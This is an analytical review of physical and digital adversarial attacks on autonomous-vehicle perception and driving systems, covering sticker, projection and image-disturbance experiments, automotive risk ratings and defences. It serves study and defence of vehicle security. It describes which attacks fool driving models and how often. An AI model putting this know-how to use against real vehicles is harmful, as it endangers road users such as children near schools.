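### Altered signs and four commercial cars

For the study of commercial traffic-sign recognition, researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide signs from detectors, and generated the stickers for each attack using two publicly available types of detector. They then drove the cars past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs. Because some cars recognise only one of these signs, there were 30 combinations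 of car, sign, attack and detector type. The researchers tested each combination three times.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the sign every time despite the stickers, and in the other two it never did. The attacks therefore succeeded in 6.67 per cent of combinations, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer to other models. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. One used an attack that had transferred in only 18.9 per cent of cases in its original paper, so a commercial system can also be easier to fool than the academic models.

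To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers tested how long the cars stored a detected sign. They displayed a sign in front of each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still registered the sign after 60 seconds, far longer than an ordinary tracker would keep it.

With such a memory, an attacker can hide a sign only if the detector misses it in all 86 frames (the last column of the earlier table). When the researchers recalculated the success rates of existing attacks on this basis, some that had scored about 50 to 90 per cent by the usual measures fell to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker knew the model. An attack that makes a false sign appear, however, can succeed every time even if it works in only half of the frames.

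Memory does not explain all the failed attacks, however. All six attacks on the car without a long memory failed, while the car that failed to show two altered stop signs had a long memory. Poor transfer from the public detectors to the commercial ones probably accounts for part of the result.

Each combination was also tested only three times, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. Bad luck is a much less likely explanation for 84 failures in 84 runs, so the low overall rate is more reliable than the result for any single combination.

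The test took place on sunny afternoons on the roof of a parking structure, where the cars could drive at only 5 mph. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 50 km/h. The cars therefore had about six times as long to detect each sign, and the same stickers might work better on a normal road. The researchers counted an attack as successful when the sign failed to appear on the car's display. The driver then misses a reminder, but they did not test whether a car would drive through a junction on its own.

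### Steering errors that build up

Memory offers less protection when the attack affects steering, because the car must constantly update its estimate of where its lane is. *Dirty Road Can Attack*, the best-known early example, tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, against road patches that look like dirt, using 80 scenarios built from recorded drives. The paper reported that the attack succeeded in more than 97.5 per cent of cases and that the car left its lane after about 0.9 seconds on average, before a typical driver would react.

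This was a closed-loop test because the computer-generated camera views followed the car as it drifted. The attack led to collisions in a simulator. A real-vehicle test injected the steering errors that the attack had caused, so it shows what such errors do to a car but not that a patch on a real road would cause them. The results also cover only one system, as it was around 2020.

The 2026 experiments on small robot cars used a real camera and a real surface. The robot had no defences and drove at 1 to 2 metres per second, steering using a single camera and a neural network. In each trial, it drove normally for 5 seconds, and then a projector cast false lane lines onto the road for 8 seconds. Over ten trials, the average deviation from normal steering was 0.274 on the robot's steering scale, compared with 0.018 without an attack.

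The same researchers also tried attacks that require software access:

| Attack | Average steering deviation | Software access needed? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | No |
| Projected lane lines | 0.274 | No |
| Small change to the camera picture, computed in one step | 0.272 | Yes |
| Small change to the camera picture, computed in ten steps | 0.419 | Yes |
| Steering command replaced after the network | 0.723 | Yes |

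On this robot, the projector disturbed the steering as much as the simpler of the two pixel attacks, so an attacker without software access could match one kind of intruder. An intruder who replaced the steering command disturbed the steering far more. The researchers did not measure whether the robot left its lane or hit anything, so the experiment shows that a false scene can turn the wheels but not how dangerous that is. A full-size car with lidar, a map and several cameras might reject the false lines.

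### A false lane change

An error in position can cause braking as well as steering. Ju and colleagues altered recorded drives to trace the effect of their patterned car through tracking, prediction and planning. They tested two sets of software for these later stages.

In the main test, the researchers designed each pattern on four-fifths of the recorded scenes and tried it on the rest. By the last of three pictures, the patterned car appeared an average of 0.52 metres from its true position. This led to an average error of 2.84 metres in the car's predicted path with one set of software and 3.02 metres with the other. The victim's planner commanded hard braking in 55.3 per cent of cases with the first set and 62.2 per cent with the second.

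The figure of 87.5 per cent given earlier comes from a different test and refers to 7 out of 8 scenes with a van. The researchers had designed the pattern on those same 8 scenes. An attacker who can choose and record the exact place may come close to that figure, but the lower figures are a better guide for an unfamiliar scene.

Ju and colleagues also showed that the way an error develops matters as well as its size. On one detector, the full attack produced a final shift of 0.68 metres, with hard braking in 57.5 and 65.0 per cent of cases. When they no longer required the shift to grow in even steps, it still reached 0.51 metres, but braking fell to 26.7 and 41.7 per cent. Another weakened version of the pattern produced a smaller shift of 0.43 metres but caused braking more often, in 46.7 and 48.3 per cent of cases. A steady false movement resembles a real lane change more closely than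 an irregular one, which looks more like noise.

Even a version that moved the car by 0.12 metres led to hard braking in 15.8 and 23.3 per cent of cases. Some of the scenes may have been so tight that almost any disturbance would cause hard braking.

"Hard braking" here means a deceleration of at least 3 metres per second squared, which is uncomfortable but far from an emergency stop. The test was also open-loop, meaning the car kept moving as it had in the recording. The experiment therefore can't show whether a real car would have stopped or released the brakes a moment later, when the other vehicle didn't arrive.

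### End-to-end driving agents

An end-to-end system may have no separate tracker in which an error could disappear, so researchers have to observe the driving itself. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) did this in closed-loop tests of two agents, Transfuser and Interfuser. Each drove a busy 1,130-metre route in the CARLA simulator while the researchers disturbed its camera images and left its other sensors alone.

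CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor. The factor starts at 1. Each collision with a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5, each collision with another vehicle by 0.6, and each red light the agent runs by 0.7. The driving scores below are for two simulated forms of signal injection, one that blurs the picture and one that adds coloured strips to it.

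| Disturbance | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur in every frame | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| Blur in every eleventh frame | 36 | 70 |
| Strong strips in every frame | 0.26 | 60 |
| Strong strips in every fourth frame | 100 | 12.6 |
| Strong strips in every eleventh frame | 21.6 | 100 |

Blurring fewer than two frames a second reduced Transfuser's score to 36. The agent finished the route, so under the scoring rules it must have hit two other vehicles. The brief errors still affected its driving, even though the frames in between were clean.

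The coloured strips had no such regular effect. Interfuser did better with occasional strips than with none, and Transfuser drove perfectly with strips in every fourth frame but badly with strips in every eleventh. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether a strip covers something important, but results from a single route can't distinguish this from chance. Interfuser's score without an attack was low because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time.

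Similar scores can also reflect different levels of danger. Transfuser scored 0.13 with the blur, completing 65 per cent of the route but collecting penalties equivalent to about nine collisions with pedestrians. It scored 0.26 with the strips because it got stuck after about three metres, without any penalty.

Neither disturbance changes the scene. The experiment is good evidence that disturbed images can make these agents drive dangerously in simulation, but an altered sign or patterned car would have to produce comparable disturbances from outside the vehicle.

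### Components and failure chains

The taxonomy by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues gives an idea of which routes from error to accident researchers have examined. They searched for papers published between January 2017 and January 2024 and narrowed 9,748 results to 21 system-level studies, 18 on cars and 3 on drones. Thirteen of the studies attack a perception module, seven attack an end-to-end model, and one attacks prediction and planning. None attacks a learned model for localisation or low-level control.

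They link each kind of model error to its usual consequences:

| Error in the model | What the vehicle then did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steering angle | Left its path and sometimes hit roadside objects | An altered billboard made a car leave the road |
| Missed or imagined object | Changed speed unexpectedly or crashed | A car hit a specially shaped traffic cone that its camera and lidar had both missed |
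| Wrong class or decision | Ignored signals or hit other vehicles | A laser changed the apparent colour of a traffic light |

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues distinguish two main chains from an altered input to a system failure. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses an error to cause a certain failure, such as steering left out of the lane. In an untargeted attack, the attacker causes any error they can and observes what happens. Targeted attacks are more effective but require more knowledge of the vehicle. Most of the studies used simulators, and only one reported a collision with pedestrians. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues think this may be because pedestrians are hard to target.

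The taxonomy also infers from the number of attacks on object detection and tracking that these are the most vulnerable parts of the vehicle, but the counts can't support that. Researchers may have studied detection because many attacks on image models were already available. Localisation could be just as fragile but studied less because it is harder to simulate, a reason the taxonomy itself suggests.

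The 21 papers also can't show how often an error in one model leads to an accident. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues left out papers that reported no system-level failure, even when the researchers had run the attack on a vehicle, so attacks that caused no such failure are mostly missing. They say research has neglected the question of why some attacks never have an effect beyond the model.

### Attacks on public roads

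Researchers carried out all the attacks described above in simulators, on recordings or with vehicles under their control. None of these studies documents a malicious scene-based attack on a public road, and they cannot establish whether one has happened.

People have deliberately interfered with autonomous vehicles in traffic by simpler means. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco calling themselves Safe Street Rebel immobilised Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, which required no knowledge of the cars' machine-learning models. Because the activists touched the vehicles, this was tampering and not a scene-based attack. Stopping is also arguably a reasonable response to an unexpected object on the bonnet.

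A subtle attack might be hard to recognise afterwards, since the vehicle's log could resemble one from an ordinary perception error. The sticker or patterned car could be gone before an investigation began, and there might be no photographs of the scene. A lack of confirmed cases would therefore be stronger evidence against frequent, serious crashes at altered signs than against isolated attempts. Analysts rating such an attack can use experiments to judge what it might do, but they have no reliable record of how often anyone tries it.

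## Rating scene-based attacks in an automotive risk assessment

Analysts cannot calculate the risk of scene-based attacks from past cases, so they have to judge impact and feasibility themselves. ISO/SAE 21434 lets them choose how to rate feasibility. According to *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023), they can use the attack potential (the effort an attacker needs) or the attack vector (the kind of access an attacker needs). They can also use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scheme for scoring software flaws. For the altered sign at the school, the choice of method can move the risk rating almost from one end of the scale to the other.

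### The impact at the school

Suppose the car operates at Level 4, so nobody inside is watching the road, and it gets its speed limits only from the camera. In the damage scenario, the car passes the school at 50 km/h and hits a child. An analyst might rate the impact as follows.

| Category | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Severe | The collision could kill the child |
| Financial | Major | The costs are substantial, but those affected can overcome them |
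| Operational | Moderate | The car still drives, but one function gives a wrong value at one place |
| Privacy | Negligible | The altered sign reveals nothing about anyone |

*Cyber-physical Security Analysis of Teleoperated Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Ghosh, 2024) applies the standard's criteria to a camera system. Under these criteria, the safety impact is severe if injuries are life-threatening or fatal. The paper also uses Michigan crash records from December 2022, in which 23 of 198 crashes involving pedestrians were fatal and 37 caused suspected serious injuries. These records support the severe rating, although they cover all types of road and so don't give the odds for a child hit at 50 km/h.

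The operational rating is more debatable. Ghosh rates the traffic disruption a misled vehicle causes as severe because he considers it a failure of a core vehicle function. Disagreement over this rating doesn't affect the highest risk value here, which comes from the safety rating.

### Scoring the effort

The analyst rates attack potential by giving points for five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the item, window of opportunity and equipment. More points mean a harder attack. For elapsed time, Abouelnaga and Jakobs list 0 points for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 4 for up to a month and 10 for up to six months. A layman scores 0 for expertise, a proficient person 3 and an expert 6. On the scale Ghosh uses, public knowledge of the item scores 0 and restricted knowledge 3. Confidential knowledge scores 7 in the standard's example. An unlimited window of opportunity scores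 0 and an easy one 1. Ordinary equipment scores 0 and specialised equipment 4.

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The table gives scores for three ways of making the car adopt the wrong limit. These scores are illustrative judgements, explained below.

| Factor | Sticker designed on a public model | Sticker designed on the car's own network | Convincing 80 sign placed over the 30 |
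|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the item | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 28 | 2 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low | High |

Designing a sticker that works throughout a car's approach takes an expert, and a month seems a reasonable estimate if the model is already available. An attacker who wants the target car's own network must extract it from another car of the same type, which takes longer and requires specialised equipment. Opportunity can be rated as easy in every case because the sign stands in a public street, although the attacker needs a few minutes without witnesses.

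One of Ghosh's examples has 17 points for time, a value missing from Abouelnaga and Jakobs's scale. If extracting the network scored 17 for time, the total would be 35 instead of 28, and the feasibility would still be very low. If somebody leaked the network, however, the next attacker would not need to extract it. The knowledge would become public, the time would fall to a month and the special equipment would be unnecessary. The total would then drop from 28 to 11, and the feasibility would rise from very low to high, even though the car and the sign had not changed.

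Ghosh then gives each threat the rating of its easiest attack path. If the analyst defines the threat as somebody making the car adopt a wrong speed limit, the false 80 sign alone makes the feasibility high. That rating would stay the same even if the analyst could prove that no sticker can fool the classifier. The analyst needs to keep a separate rating for each path, because a more robust classifier might stop the stickers but not the false sign.

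### What counts as a successful attack

According to Abouelnaga and Jakobs, attack potential describes the effort needed to mount a successful attack. Giving the public-model sticker 11 points therefore means assuming that it will work on this car after no more than a month of preparation.

Most stickers designed on public detectors failed in the test of four commercial cars, which gives reason to doubt that assumption. An attacker who wants to fool a particular commercial car may have to obtain one, test several designs on it and start again when they fail. If this takes up to six months and needs specialised equipment, the score becomes 10 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 21, which means low feasibility.

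When the impact is severe, high feasibility gives a risk value of 5 and low feasibility gives 3. Evidence on transfer therefore strongly affects this rating, although transfer is not named among the five factors. An analyst who ignores it may assume that a car on the road is as easy to fool as the academic model in a published attack. The analyst may also underestimate an attack, since one of the stickers worked better on a commercial car than its original tests suggested.

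The score does not account for the number of victims. Altering one car's lens affects only that car, while altering a sign exposes every car that passes until somebody replaces it. Two attacks can require equal effort and have equal impact on each person harmed, yet they can put very different numbers of people at risk.

### When "physical" means "very low"

The attack-vector method is much quicker because the analyst only has to decide what kind of access the attacker needs. Breier and Hou report the example ratings in Annex G of the standard, which are high for network access, medium for adjacent access, low for local access and very low for physical access. In this example, physical access gets the lowest rating regardless of the attacker's skill or the component under attack. These values are informative, so a manufacturer may justify others.

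CVSS leads to the same result by calculation. It multiplies four numbers, for the attack vector ($V$), the complexity of the attack ($C$), the privileges the attacker needs ($P$) and whether a user must do something ($U$):

$$E = 8.22 \times V \times C \times P \times U$$

For a physical attack, $V$ is 0.20. The product of the other three numbers is at most 0.556, when the attack is simple and needs no privileges or user action. The score $E$ is therefore at most about 0.91. The standard's example rates every score up to 1.05 as very low, the bottom category, so even the easiest physical attack gets that rating. Breier and Hou give maximum scores of 2.52 for local access, 2.84 for adjacent access and 3.89 for network access.

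Giving a low rating to attacks that require physical access makes sense in ordinary computer security. Someone who has to open a control unit must get to one particular car, avoid its owner, and repeat the work for the next car, while someone working over a network can attack thousands of cars from one place.

CVSS labels an attack physical if the attacker must touch or manipulate the vulnerable component. Someone who alters a road sign touches only a metal plate in a public street, while the vulnerable component is the classifier. The attacker doesn't need the car's owner to be absent and doesn't have to repeat the work for each car. Physical attacks are rated low because physical access is usually hard to get, and that reason doesn't apply here.

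The other labels do not fit well either. Network and adjacent access describe connections between computers, and local access means the attacker can already use the device in some way. Adjacent access, which covers short-range radio links such as Bluetooth, is the closest match because the attacker must be nearby but need not touch the car. An analyst could choose it but should record that no network connection exists.

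The choice of label greatly affects the risk. The next table uses the severe safety impact from the school. Its matrix is the standard's example for combining impact and feasibility. Its formula is the one Ghosh uses, $R = 1 + I \times F$, where $I$ is 2 for a severe impact and $F$ is 0 for very low feasibility, 1 for low, 1.5 for medium and 2 for high.

| How the analyst rates the altered sign | Feasibility | Risk from the matrix | Risk from the formula |
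|---|---|---|---|
| Attack potential, public-model sticker works within a month | High | 5 | 5 |
| Attack potential, after months of trials on a real car | Low | 3 | 3 |
| Attack vector, labelled "adjacent" | Medium | 4 | 4 |
| Attack vector, labelled "physical" | Very low | 2 | 1 |

The difference between 2 and 1 in the last row matters because the standard lets manufacturers skip much of its development and validation work when the risk value is 1. A manufacturer that combines the attack-vector method with the formula could conclude that an attack able to kill a child needs almost no further attention.

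The label can also affect how thoroughly the manufacturer develops and tests the function. Annex E of the standard has an example scheme of cybersecurity assurance levels, in which higher levels call for more rigorous work. Breier and Hou note that the scheme gives physical attacks level 1 if the impact is moderate or major and level 2 if it is severe, the lowest level available for each impact.

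Even attacks that involve touching the car can be easier than the attack-vector method implies. Ghosh gives a sticker on a camera lens 4 points, all for the window of opportunity, so its feasibility is high. He gives tape on a traffic sign 0 points on every factor, assuming a layman with unlimited opportunity. That score underestimates the difficulty if the tape must produce one particular wrong reading, but it is reasonable if the attacker only wants to make the sign unreadable.

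Attack potential is the better method for rating scene-based attacks because it lets an analyst record that the attack happens in public, needs ordinary materials and may fail on the target car. However, it takes more work, and its point values are open to dispute.

### One weakness, rated for safety and for security

Pavlitska and colleagues combine the TARA with the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) from functional safety. Both analyses start from the same item, here camera perception. For each weakness of the network, the analysts consider in the HARA how it could cause an accident without an attacker, and in the TARA how an attacker could exploit it. Finally, they compare the safety goals with the security goals.

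A HARA uses severity, exposure and controllability instead of impact and feasibility. Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and controllability is how well a driver or other people could prevent the harm. Pavlitska and colleagues assign the worst controllability category to crafted inputs that make the network misclassify something, because a vehicle at Level 4 or above cannot fall back on a driver.

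If the car misreads the school sign and adopts the wrong limit, a Level 2 driver who sees children ahead may still brake, but nobody is expected to brake in the Level 4 car. An ordinary TARA does not rate controllability separately, so the analyst has to account for the missing driver in the damage scenario. Exposure is less useful than controllability in security analysis, because an attacker can choose the conditions. A car may rarely meet a sign so dirty that 30 looks like 80, but an attacker can target the road outside a school when children arrive.

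The two analyses can also rank weaknesses differently. Pavlitska and colleagues find that a network's failure to reject implausible objects, such as a pedestrian floating in the air, has a relatively low safety impact but a higher security risk. A pedestrian seldom appears to float by accident, but an attacker can create that impression deliberately.

### Why published ratings disagree

Pavlitska and colleagues give a crafted object placed in the scene the same ratings as their sticker on a vehicle. Both are rated high risk, with medium feasibility because the attacker must be physically present. Ghosh scores tape on a sign as the easiest kind of attack, while the attack-vector method would put it in the hardest category. The assessments therefore treat physical presence as no obstacle, a moderate obstacle or a nearly decisive one.

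In *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty and Chen (2024) attempt to compare the risks of physical attacks numerically. They surveyed 56 papers on such attacks published between 2017 and 2023 and sorted the attacks into eight types. They define risk as the likelihood that somebody would use a type of attack in real life. They score each type 1, 2/3 or 1/3 on how easy it is to deploy, how inconspicuous it is and how little it costs, then multiply the three scores.

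| Type of attack | Ease of deployment | Inconspicuousness | Low cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image of an object | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Printed patch | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage over a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Projection | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
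| Sound | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

The scores are useful only for ranking attacks, so a score of 1 does not mean that an attack is certain. Chakraborty and Chen acknowledge that they chose the values subjectively and that real ones would require a user study. They also identified four factors that they didn't use: the attacker's knowledge, how often the attack succeeds, how well it works in different conditions, and whether researchers had tested it on a whole vehicle. A printed image would therefore keep its score of 1 even if no current car reacted to it.

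Some places in the ranking depend on a single judgement. The projector gets the same cost score as laser equipment, which Chakraborty and Chen say can cost around $10,000. If the projector counted as cheap, its score would rise from 0.04 to 0.11, and projection would move from joint last to fifth place, above electromagnetic interference. Lasers score low partly because the equipment is visible at the roadside. The lidar spoofing device that Sato and colleagues described in 2025 worked from up to 110 metres away, so an attacker may now find it easier to stay out of sight, though the equipment is not necessarily cheaper.

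The table's best-supported conclusion is that printed objects rank first. They are cheap, easy to put up and easy to mistake for advertising, and they would stay near the top under most reasonable scores. The altered sign, which ranks second, resembles the printed patch.

Ghosh's published ratings seem to contradict this for attacks with light. He gives a remote attack that causes flare in a camera lens 17 points for time, 6 for expertise, 0 for knowledge, 4 for opportunity and 7 for equipment. The total of 34 means very low feasibility by his own bands, but his table lists it as medium. With a severe safety impact, this error raises the risk from 1 to 4. If the rating is corrected to match the points, Ghosh largely agrees with Chakraborty and Chen that such attacks are difficult. The same table also lists a remote attack on automatic camera control as high, though its 15 points should make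 it medium. That error doesn't change the final rating for the threat, because the sticker on the lens is an easier path to the same result.

The assessments also differ in which attackers they include. Pavlitska and colleagues give poisoned training data the highest feasibility of all their examples, calling it "easy injection". By their ratings, getting manipulated pictures into the training data is easier than putting a sticker on a vehicle. That may be true if the manufacturer collects pictures from public sources, but much less so if it records and checks its own. Chakraborty and Chen leave poisoning out of their ranking because they study only physical attacks.

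Being hard to notice also means different things in the two papers. For Chakraborty and Chen, it mostly means escaping the notice of people and security systems near the road, so a specially shaped object can score well if it looks harmless. Pavlitska and colleagues rate semantically inconsistent objects as low in feasibility because a vehicle that monitored its own perception could detect them. An object can escape a human observer's notice but be detected by such a check, or the reverse.

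*A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Grosse and Alahi, 2024) covers the widest range of attacks. It reviews more than 170 papers, including work on adversarial examples, backdoors, privacy breaches and the unauthorised copying of models, and introduces qualitative measures of exposure and severity. These correspond loosely to feasibility and impact, although Pavlitska and colleagues note that the assessment is not a complete TARA. Grosse and Alahi's main criticism is that the field needs more realistic security evaluations and should spread attention more evenly over sensors, threat models and attacks. They also call for more research on transfer and on whole systems, the evidence an analyst lacks when deciding between 11 and 21 points for the school sign.

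Pavlitska and colleagues say the main limitation of their analysis is that their ratings are subjective, since they used neither incident data nor a panel of independent experts. Agreement between assessments would also be weak evidence for the ratings if the assessors had read the same papers.

### Adding the classifier's robustness to the score

The five factors of attack potential were designed for conventional products, so none of them measures how well a neural network withstands altered inputs. Ghosh proposes adding a sixth, the AI robustness factor. The analyst tests the network in normal, abnormal and adversarial conditions and gives more points if it performs well, because a robust network is harder to attack.

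Ghosh tries this on three cases. In the first, a defended network recognises speed-limit signs under several attacks with 80 to 90 per cent accuracy, which he counts as good. The total is 17, and he rates the feasibility of the attacks as low. In the second, a patch on the back of a truck faces poor defences. The total is 9, and he rates feasibility as moderate. The third case assumes no defence and has a total of 8, and he rates feasibility as high.

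The principle is sound, but the numbers are not ready for use. On Ghosh's revised three-band scale, totals of 8 and 9 both fall in the middle band (7 to 12), so the third case should also be rated moderate. On the standard's original bands, a total of 17 would mean medium feasibility rather than low. The scoring can also count a poor network twice, because attacking one may already take less time and expertise.

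Ghosh also divides the risk formula's result by one plus a mitigation factor, which is larger when someone can detect and control the attack. With the original values for a severe impact and high feasibility, the numerator is 5, so a mitigation factor of 1 reduces the risk to 2.5. The calculation can now account for a Level 2 driver's chance to brake, but its result can fall below 1, so it no longer fits the standard's scale from 1 to 5.

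### An audit of a traffic-sign classifier

Before analysts can include robustness in a rating, someone has to decide how to test it and what counts as good enough. BSI worked on this with the automotive supplier ZF and the IT testing company TÜViT. When the project ended, BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022) reported that suitable standards and methods for AI-specific risks in vehicles were still missing.

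In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues describe the resulting audit. They derived 50 requirements from existing safety and security standards, covering performance, robustness, explainability, monitoring and documentation, and stated how strongly they recommend each one at each of the four risk levels of functional safety. Von Twickel also reported the audit's main figures.

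The team compared ten possible applications and chose a traffic-sign assistant for the first trial because it was simple and needed few resources. They rated its safety relevance as low because it only shows the driver a sign. Lane keeping had high safety relevance and was just as easy to attack, but would have taken more work to test. The team trained the classifier, a common type of network, on a public collection of German signs without adding altered or degraded pictures. The classifier did not come from a car on sale.

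The team tried out three of the 50 requirements.

| Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | 2,580 pictures with simulated heavy rain | About 79 per cent correct: failed |
| The same | The same procedure with a pixel attack | About 21 per cent correct: failed |
| Training, test and evaluation data are independent | Inspection of documents, code and data | Passed |
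| The model's decisions can be explained | 60 pictures for each of 43 types of sign | Passed |

The explanations showed that the classifier relied mainly on the centre of the picture, where the sign was. A network can therefore rely on the right part of the picture and still give the wrong answer under attack.

Alagarswamy and colleagues present the 90 per cent threshold for the worst-case test as an example, and say that experts would have to justify it for a real vehicle. Ghosh counts an accuracy of 80 to 90 per cent as good, but it would fall short of this threshold. Deciding how robust a network has to be is as much a judgement as assigning the points for expertise or opportunity.

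The pixel attack was also severe, allowing changes of up to 0.3, or 30 per cent of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do. Bouzidi and colleagues allowed about 3 per cent. Alagarswamy and colleagues point out that the pixel attack was digital, and that physical attacks in the environment are a larger real-world threat and more important to test against.

For the TARA of the school sign, the audit shows that an ordinary classifier can have the weakness the attacker needs. It doesn't show how long a sticker would take to design or whether it would work at distances from 60 metres down to 20. The rain result is easier to apply because rain occurs without an attacker, but it too came from a simulation. Alagarswamy and colleagues planned to repeat the most interesting tests with real hardware and to develop the requirements into a formal technical guideline.

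### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 155 is the most directly binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity. It covers cars, vans, buses and lorries at every level of automation in the countries that apply it, including Japan and the members of the European Union but not the United States. Manufacturers must assess the risks to each vehicle type, treat them proportionately and monitor attacks once the vehicles are on the road. The regulation's list of threats includes manipulation of the information a sensor collects, but the example it gives is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. It sets no minimum accuracy for classifying altered road signs.

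Alagarswamy et al. (2023) observed that the regulation did not address aspects specific to AI. Its general duty to assess risks is still broad enough to include scene-based attacks, since manufacturers must look beyond the listed threats. But the regulation doesn't prescribe how to rate feasibility. A manufacturer could list an altered sign as a threat, label it "physical", rate its feasibility very low and do little more, unless the approval authority objected. The NIS Cooperation Group (2026), through which EU member states cooperate on cybersecurity, found that the EU's approval rules address many of the top risks to connected and automated vehicles but cannot cover all of them.

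ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, whether or not they drive themselves. Pavlitska and colleagues consider its guidance on machine learning the most comprehensive among the standards they compare. It addresses poor robustness directly and recommends redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data. These measures can help against manipulated input even when they are meant to prevent accidents. Manufacturers can choose to follow the specification, and customers can require it in a contract, but it is not a law.

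The EU AI Act has stricter requirements for high-risk AI systems, but as adopted in 2024, most of them do not apply directly to vehicles under the EU's type-approval law, whatever their level of automation. The Act requires high-risk systems to be robust and secure, and the attacks that providers must address where appropriate include inputs designed to make a model err. Pavlitska and colleagues list automated driving as a high-risk application to which such duties apply. For type-approved vehicles, however, the European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes certain rules under the vehicle legislation. A specific duty for EU-approved cars to withstand altered signs would therefore have to come from the vehicle rules.

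## Defences when the scene cannot be authenticated

Signing and encrypting all the data inside a car does not stop the altered sign at the school from reaching the classifier. A camera with a secret key can add a cryptographic tag to each picture, so that the receiving computer can check that the picture came from this camera and that nobody has changed it since. This check would expose the malware that Jha and colleagues studied, which altered pictures on their way to the perception system. But the camera also gives a valid tag to a picture of the altered sign, because it did take that picture. If electromagnetic interference disturbs the camera before it computes the tag, the damaged picture gets a valid tag too.

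Software checks have the same limit. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) describes a small test car whose control unit regularly computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of its perception software. A changed hash reveals tampering with the model's weights, but altering a road sign leaves the software, and therefore the hash, unchanged. The remaining defences make the AI harder to mislead or compare its output with other information. All of them depend on the attacker being unable to change certain parts of the car.

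### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer adds altered pictures with correct labels to the training data. The aim is to find model weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part is the pixel attack described earlier, which searches for the most harmful small change $\delta$ to a picture $x$. The outer part chooses the weights that keep the average loss low despite that change. Training this way adds no computing time on the road, but it requires more computation than ordinary training and can make the model less accurate on ordinary pictures.

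An attacker who knows how a detector was trained can use a kind of change that the training did not cover. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained a stop-sign detector on pictures with simulated stickers, then tested it on a simple pixel attack. Its average precision was 41 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the original detector. Training on a mixture of four kinds of altered picture raised the figure to 89 per cent.

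The mixture worked less well against the stickers themselves, which are the more realistic threat from an outsider. The share of signs the detector found rose from 84 to 89 per cent, but its average precision fell from 89 to 82 per cent.

Before the car reaches the road, an attacker who can poison the training data or replace the finished weights can remove the protection that adversarial training provides.

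### Input filtering

Filters change the camera's picture before it reaches the network, to destroy the attacker's pattern while keeping real objects recognisable. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, and bit-depth reduction allows fewer levels of brightness. Randomisation resizes the picture or adds noise unpredictably. A diffusion model, a network trained to generate realistic images, can reconstruct the whole picture.

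Chen, Wang and colleagues compared these filters with adversarial training on OpenPilot, whose network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. They altered that vehicle's pixels in recorded videos. The table gives the average error under their strongest attack. A positive error means that the network overestimated the distance.

| Defence | Error within 20 m | Error at 60 to 80 m | Added time per picture |
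|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 m | 8.5 m | None |
| Median blurring | 25.6 m | 2.2 m | About 20 ms |
| Bit-depth reduction | 28.9 m | 0.9 m | About 20 ms |
| Randomisation | 5.0 m | −21.3 m | About 20 ms |
| Diffusion model | 5.0 m | −3.8 m | 1 to 2 s |
| Mixed adversarial training | 5.8 m | 1.5 m | None |

Three of the defences removed more than four-fifths of the error at close range, where error is most dangerous. However, these figures are averages in which errors in opposite directions cancel out, so they may overstate how well the vehicle would drive.

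Some defences also made distance estimates worse when nobody was attacking. With random noise in the image, the undefended network misjudged the distance to vehicles 60 to 80 metres away by an average of 0.14 metres. Randomisation made them seem 24 metres too close, and mixed adversarial training made them seem 43 metres too close. A car relying on these estimates might brake for a vehicle that is still far away. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that mixed training sacrifices accuracy at long range, but the 43-metre error is an outlier, since the network with mixed training never had an average error above 1.5 metres at that range under the deliberate attacks.

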